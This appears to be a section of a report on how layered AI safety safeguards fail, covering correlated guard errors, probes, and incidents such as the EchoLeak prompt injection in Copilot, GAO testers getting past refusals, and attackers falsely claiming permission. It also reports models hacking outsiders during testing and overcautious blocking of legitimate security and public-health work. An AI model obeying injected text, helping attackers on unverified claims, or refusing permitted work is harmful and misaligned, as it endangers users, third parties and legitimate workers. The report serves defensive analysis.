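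The substitutions were uneven across the collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection that the rules handled worst, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules, so comparing the collections partly meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to keep only the results from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang instead reported all the batches and examined the two versions separately, finding little correlation between the rules and either version.

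Changing the model version can greatly change a single layer's results. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions and flagged 76 harmless ones. Changes in how Yang ran the test explain some of this difference, because an older set of results labeled Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. In all three sets of results, the judges still overlapped with each other much more than with the rules.

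### Errors that language models share

Broader studies of language models support Yang's finding about the judges, though less directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

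Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this applies to safety judgements, then after replacing two mediocre judges with two excellent ones, each judge would miss fewer cases, but the share of misses they have in common might increase.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't apply directly to safety layers. Two guards that both miss a harmful request have given the same wrong answer, "allowed", so their agreement when both are wrong is always 100%. The relevant measure for a pipeline is how often both guards are wrong on the same request, which the 60% figure doesn't show.

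Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An output guard could likewise miss the main model's factual mistakes. In the pharmacy example, it might approve a wrong dose because both models learned the same wrong fact.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven developers answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions their errors had an average phi of 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

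effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same average phi, no number of extra judges could raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

Kohli's measure describes how much a vote or an average gains from extra judges, whereas Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers describe how often all layers miss the same case. For Yang's two judges, with a phi of 0.43, Kohli's formula would give 1.4, compared with 1.3 under Yang's measure.

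Kohli's panel also decided by majority, and on a second set of questions the majority was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge. A safety pipeline usually lets any layer block a request, so if the guards judge the same text side by side, an extra guard can't cause more misses by outvoting a better one, though it can still add false refusals.

### Why the two main studies are hard to compare

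Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that most extra layers are nearly useless, but Yang's suggest that the right one can be very valuable. The studies' designs differ enough that both could be correct.

| | Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 100 requests to a chat model | 560 actions proposed by agents |
| Attacker | Adapts the prompt to each safeguard or stack | None |
| Layers | Some read the main model's internal numbers or change its input | All judge the action's text separately |

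Yang's set-up fits the joint-miss formula almost exactly, because the layers judge the same text side by side and can't affect each other. It shows how the layers behave on a fixed set of dangerous actions. But an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, leaving the judge as the only protection. Yang therefore warns against treating a value near 2 as protection from an attack aimed at both layers.

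Alotaibi and Ahmed tested what happens when an attacker adapts. Their likelihood filter was perfect against one kind of attack and useless against another, which shows the risk for a rule layer. However, they tested small, old models and seven mostly weak safeguards, none of which resembled Yang's written rules about actions. Neither study measured a rule layer and a strong judge together under an adaptive attack, the combination a company building agents would most want to know about.

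Yang relied on the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which reported phi values of 0.30 to 0.75 between safeguards. Yang noted that the correlations between judges were of similar size, but this is weak confirmation because the earlier values came from separate attacks on each safeguard, while Yang's came from verdicts on identical text. The revised version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study also showed that repeated attacks on an unprotected model can produce a phi of 0.62.

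The revision reversed the result for six layers. In the first version, separate tests predicted 19% attack success and a direct attack achieved 0%, so the stack looked much stronger than predicted. In the revised version, the prediction was 47% and the direct attack achieved 57%. One reason may be that the first version set thresholds on the same harmless prompts it used to measure false refusals. Setting them on outside text raised attack success through the token-anomaly filter from 35% to 64%. The first version's 0% result also showed only that one search had found no prompt that passed all six layers.

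Both studies recommend testing the assembled stack. Yang also recommends first choosing layers that work by different methods, as did the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The revised version is more cautious about this advice because its correlations could not show which safeguards duplicate each other.

### Combining probes with text classifiers

Probes don't work from text as ordinary guard models do, so they offer another test of whether a different method produces different errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports such a test, in which Anthropic compared a probe with two small text classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain information about weapons. Anthropic set each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

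The probe did almost as well as the better text classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with that classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The probe's ranking of the attacks also resembled the small text classifier's ranking less than the other text classifier's did, even though the probe had learned from the same collection of examples, with labels supplied by a text classifier. Reading a different kind of input was apparently enough to make its errors differ.

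Letting either layer block a request is one way to use this difference, and averaging their scores is another. If two classifiers make different mistakes, a harmless request that gets a high score from one will seldom get a high score from the other, so its average stays low. The builder can then block requests at a lower average score without refusing more harmless ones, and catch harmful requests that each classifier scores as only moderately suspicious.

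The comparison probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they used to measure success. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the effect on that pair is unlikely to be large. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the classifiers ranked attacks, but did not report phi or joint misses.

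Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind with the arrangement described earlier, in which a language model judges only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. When the language model judged 8% of the prompts, the pair had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The probe must therefore have been right on some prompts that the language model would have misjudged, and these must have outweighed the mistakes that only the probe made. The margins of error were wide, and the tests covered only prompts about cyberattacks.

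These results come mostly from attacks that nobody had adapted to the combined system. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 that the search had adapted to get past it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes are more complex than this one, so they may hold up better. On that question, Anthropic's later bounty tests, in which people attacked the finished system for an estimated 1,700 hours, are better evidence than its results on stored attacks.

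## Incidents and field tests in deployed products

Reports from deployed products concern real users and sometimes real harm. They seldom show which layer failed, because outsiders usually see only the final answer. Most show that a kind of failure can happen in a product but not how common it is, since only the company knows how many similar requests its layers stopped.

### EchoLeak: one email past three protections

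Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and other company documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by emailing an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything; the leak happened when they later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information but does not reproduce it.

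The email contained hidden instructions for Copilot, a form of prompt injection. They made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software sent those details out when it tried to load the image. Three protections should have prevented this:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Detect text that tries to give Copilot orders | The email read like a request to the employee, but Copilot followed it |
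| Link filter on answers | Remove links to outside websites | The filter recognised one way of writing a link, and the chat window also understood another |
| Browser rule | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from unapproved addresses |

The first two failures are input mismatches, because the classifier and Copilot interpreted the same email differently, and the link filter and the chat window interpreted the same answer differently. In the third, which is similar, the browser rule checked the address it was given, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, but could not check where Teams would send the request next.

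Each protection also depended on an assumption about what came after it. A link that got past the filter would still have needed a click from the employee if the chat window had not loaded images automatically. The browser rule blocked images from unknown addresses, which stopped a simpler version of the attack, but it relied on approved services not passing requests on to anyone else. The Teams service was built to fetch previews of other pages, and its engineers presumably had no reason to think of it as part of Copilot's defences.

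The three protections worked by very different methods, which is better in theory, but an attacker could still defeat them one at a time, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their pipeline. Once the attacker had bypassed the classifier and link filter, the attack worked on any employee who clicked the link. To make it work without a click, the attacker only had to bypass the browser rule as well.

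None of the three protections controlled whether an outsider's email could influence an answer drawn from internal files. A rule based on where text comes from could do so without having to recognise an attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend using only internal sources unless the user asks to include outside email, and they write that EchoLeak would then fail by design. Yet in their table of eight possible measures, they mark this one as failing to stop an automatic leak, probably because they judge each step of the attack separately. The table is theoretical, since they ran no experiments. The rule would also make Copilot less useful to someone whose work depends on emails from customers.

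Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

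Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as "AI command injection", which doesn't indicate that three protections had failed in sequence. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists no version number for the affected product, so customers can't use its record to work out when their own Copilot changed. The useful detail came from the flaw's discoverers, who had reason to publish it once the flaw was fixed.

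*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported that encryption hid malicious instructions until they were inside a protected computing environment, which seems to be another input mismatch.

### Chatbots that refused and then helped

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released in November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two produced plans involving explosives, and two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

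The platforms' safety layers responded to GAO's prompts with refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the testers got past these obstacles with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

GAO's tests are good evidence that a persistent person could get dangerous help from leading products in early 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because GAO ran only one test on each platform. If only half of such attempts succeeded, all four tests would still succeed one time in sixteen. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests.

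The tests can't identify the failing layer. Removing information suggests that something checked the text after the model had written it, and suspending an account suggests monitoring beyond a single message. But several faults could produce the same final result:

- The main model's built-in refusal might have given way after many turns.
- A guard might have judged each message separately and missed the plan that was taking shape.
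- A monitor might have flagged the conversation correctly but acted only after the user had the answer, as GPT-5's did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

Telling these apart would require the companies' internal records.

One company gave GAO a partial account of its records. According to FedScoop, it classed a third of more than 300 prompts as answered benignly, a third as refused and a third as redirected towards something less harmful. None of these groups obviously includes harmful answers, yet GAO got a plan from every platform. Rounding might have hidden a few harmful answers, or the company and GAO might have disagreed about what counts as harmful, which would be a rule mismatch.

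A third possibility is that most of the answers were harmless separately and dangerous only in combination. GAO found that the information in the plans wasn't new. But the platforms assembled it within hours, which might have taken a person weeks or months. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag public facts about, say, how electrical equipment works. Jones and colleagues exploited a similar weakness across two models in their experiment.

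Larger field tests give better estimates of how products differ. CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds planning violence and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Cisco researchers separately tested 15 models by gradually steering conversations towards biological weapons. The Next Web reports that their success rates ranged from 8% to 88%.

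A spread that wide suggests that the choice of product matters a great deal, but the tests don't show whether the difference comes from the models or the layers around them. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) deliberately tested consumer products instead of only the models underneath them, and describes the model's training as one of three safety layers. A useful next step would be to test a product and its underlying model with the same conversations and compare the results. This would give a rough estimate of what the product's other layers add, provided the developer's version of the model had no filters of its own.

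### Alerts that nothing acted on

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the company's liability as unresolved in late 2026, so the claims below about the safety layers are allegations unless attributed to OpenAI.

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Of those messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

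If this is accurate, it is a hand-off mismatch with severe consequences. The choice of threshold can't explain the lack of response, because even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alerts. The scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. The Raines present them as a record of what the company's live monitoring found, but a court would have to establish that the live monitoring produced the same results.

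The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made detection trigger action, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books and for certain images. The comparison is imperfect because a refusal to reproduce a book may come from the model's training, with no separate monitor involved. An alert about suicide also needs to reach a person who can help, and ending the conversation might be the wrong response to someone in danger, as the medical assistant described earlier illustrates.

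#### Disagreement in both directions

The detector's scores and the main model's replies allegedly conflicted in two opposite ways. For months the detector flagged messages while the model continued the conversation. On the last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the detector gave it a self-harm score of 0%. The model's reply, as quoted in the *First Amended Complaint*, indicates that it had interpreted the photograph correctly. The Raines stress that the system had months of earlier conversations to draw on. If the detector scored the image separately, it had none of that context, which would make the second conflict an input mismatch.

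The rules for the main model had also changed. According to the Raines, ChatGPT was originally supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care with the subject. By the Raines' account, the detector still flagged self-harm. They note that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February change, but the timing alone does not show that the change caused the increase.

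There is a reasonable case for letting a model keep talking to a distressed person, since a flat refusal can leave them with nobody to talk to. But this policy relies more on other safety layers to detect when the conversation is going wrong. When a company relaxes a model's refusals on a subject, it should also check what happens to the detector's alerts on that subject.

Testing could have missed this problem because the tests were short. The Raines cite figures OpenAI published with GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in longer conversations. In an August 2025 post that the complaint quotes, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

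OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy in a court filing but said that ChatGPT did not cause it. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported significant risk factors dating from years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, The Decoder reports. The family disputes this account.

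Both sides could be right about the safety layers. ChatGPT might have recommended help 100 times while no alert reached anyone outside the conversation. In that case, the model's response was the only active protection, and it could work only if the person at risk acted on the advice.

OpenAI has since described a way to address this hand-off. Parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, and the company plans to let users choose someone to notify when they may need support. A false alarm would do more harm if it reached a relative or friend instead of a log file, so OpenAI may need a different threshold for notifications than for internal flags.

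More evidence may come from the courts, since lawyers can demand internal records that researchers never get. A California court has combined similar cases into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further suits by eight state attorneys general. These suits were coordinated and share long identical passages, so their number adds little weight to the allegations.

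### Settings that removed two protections at once

A safety layer can also fail because someone switched it off or changed something near it. A 2026 example comes from safety testing in Britain, not from a product. Testers gave AI models internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models then took 19 actions aimed at hacking outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

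Each setting made sense separately. Testers turn classifiers off to find out what a model can do, and provide internet access to make the tasks realistic. But turning off the classifiers is safe only if something else keeps the model away from outsiders, and internet access removed that barrier. The testers had not told the models to stay off the internet, and weren't sure whether the models understood that their actions were real. A written rule against internet access while the classifiers are off would have prevented the combination, even without better detection.

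An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that an incident with its models also happened under reduced safeguards that do not reflect ordinary use. That is a fair objection to treating such incidents as product failures, but product teams control similar settings. A developer can leave a third-party filter in a mode that only records problems while a colleague gives the same assistant a new tool, and neither choice looks dangerous to the person making it.

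Outsiders can seldom trace a product accident to a change of this kind because they would need a record of which settings and versions were active at the time. Even the customer may lack this record when a service switches models or, as happened to Yang's research panel, supplies a version nobody requested. Logging every layer's version and settings with each request would add little overhead and make later accidents much easier to explain.

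### Attackers who simply claimed permission

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published evidence in August 2026 that many attackers don't need to look for mismatches between safety layers to get into deployed products. Its researchers collected logs of prompts that malicious users had left on computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Most of the time, a user claimed to have permission to do something and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

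One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, asked for software to flood targets with traffic and described the work as testing home networks. The model asked some questions and then built the software. As the real purpose became clearer, the model rightly began to object repeatedly, but by then it had already supplied the basic software.

In another case, a user wanted to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first identified the messages as deceptive because the recipients had no account with the company named in them. The user then claimed that these people had been customers all along. The model accepted this claim without evidence and invented an explanation for database names that contradicted the claim.

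Other users put the claim that they had permission in files that the model reads at the start of every session, so they didn't have to repeat it. The operators of a system called Hephaestus split their attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow task described in neutral language. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. The operators broke into several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

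The models did not always comply. Some would not test a company's systems without proof of authorisation, and one refused to change a live service even under a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. But the refusals were inconsistent. A Brazilian user was refused help with one attack, while in other sessions a short claim to own the site was enough to get help.

These logs can't show how common any of this is. Talos obtained them because the users made mistakes, and attackers skilled enough to use elaborate disguises may also be better at deleting their logs. People who gave up after one refusal would leave little to find. Logs from a user's computer also leave out the scores from any filters the AI company ran, so they can't show whether a guard missed the request or flagged it without effect.

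Still, the logs weaken the case for focusing on mismatches between layers. A lie about ownership may fool two guards even when both receive the same text, apply the same rule and pass on their verdicts correctly. Using guards built by different companies would help only a little, because the text they all read doesn't show whether the user's claim is true. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such a request is hard for every layer that relies on the user's word.

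Hephaestus is a partial exception, because a guard that checked the whole operation instead of single requests might have detected the attack. The guard would have had little activity to check if the operators had run models on their own computers.

### Legitimate work that the layers stop

Filters that block requests regardless of any claim of permission also block people whose claims are true. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He had also been unable to check whether published attacks would work on his services, and an older Claude model offered as an alternative also resisted.

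Anthropic has a programme for exempting verified security workers. The engineer objected that he would have to wait several business days, submit an identity document and give up special terms on data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair. This is one angry customer's account and doesn't establish which layer intervened. But if one part of a pipeline finds a flaw and another prevents the repair, the owner is left with a known weakness that remains unfixed, which is an awkward result for a safety measure.

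Security teams seem to meet this problem often enough that Cisco Talos has named it the AI "safety penalty" and calls it a growing hurdle. It also affects work outside software. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The same article reports that Cisco succeeded in getting information about biological weapons, so the same kind of filter can be too strict for a public health agency and too lenient for a patient attacker.

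The engineer argues that safeguards burden only honest users, because criminals switch to models without them. Cisco Talos found someone who switched after a refusal, and the unrestricted model completed the task. But when a model objected, the user who controlled the televisions kept arguing with it rather than switching, which suggests that switching takes effort, at least for people with little skill. Refusals probably slow such users down more than they slow experts.

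Evidence from outside the conversation could reduce both misses and false refusals. A service could ask someone who wants a website tested to publish a code on it, and then restrict the agent's tools to sites that pass. Tool permissions would then depend on a fact the user can't just assert, and the check could take minutes instead of days. It would not prove ownership, however, because a criminal who has already broken into a server could also publish the code.
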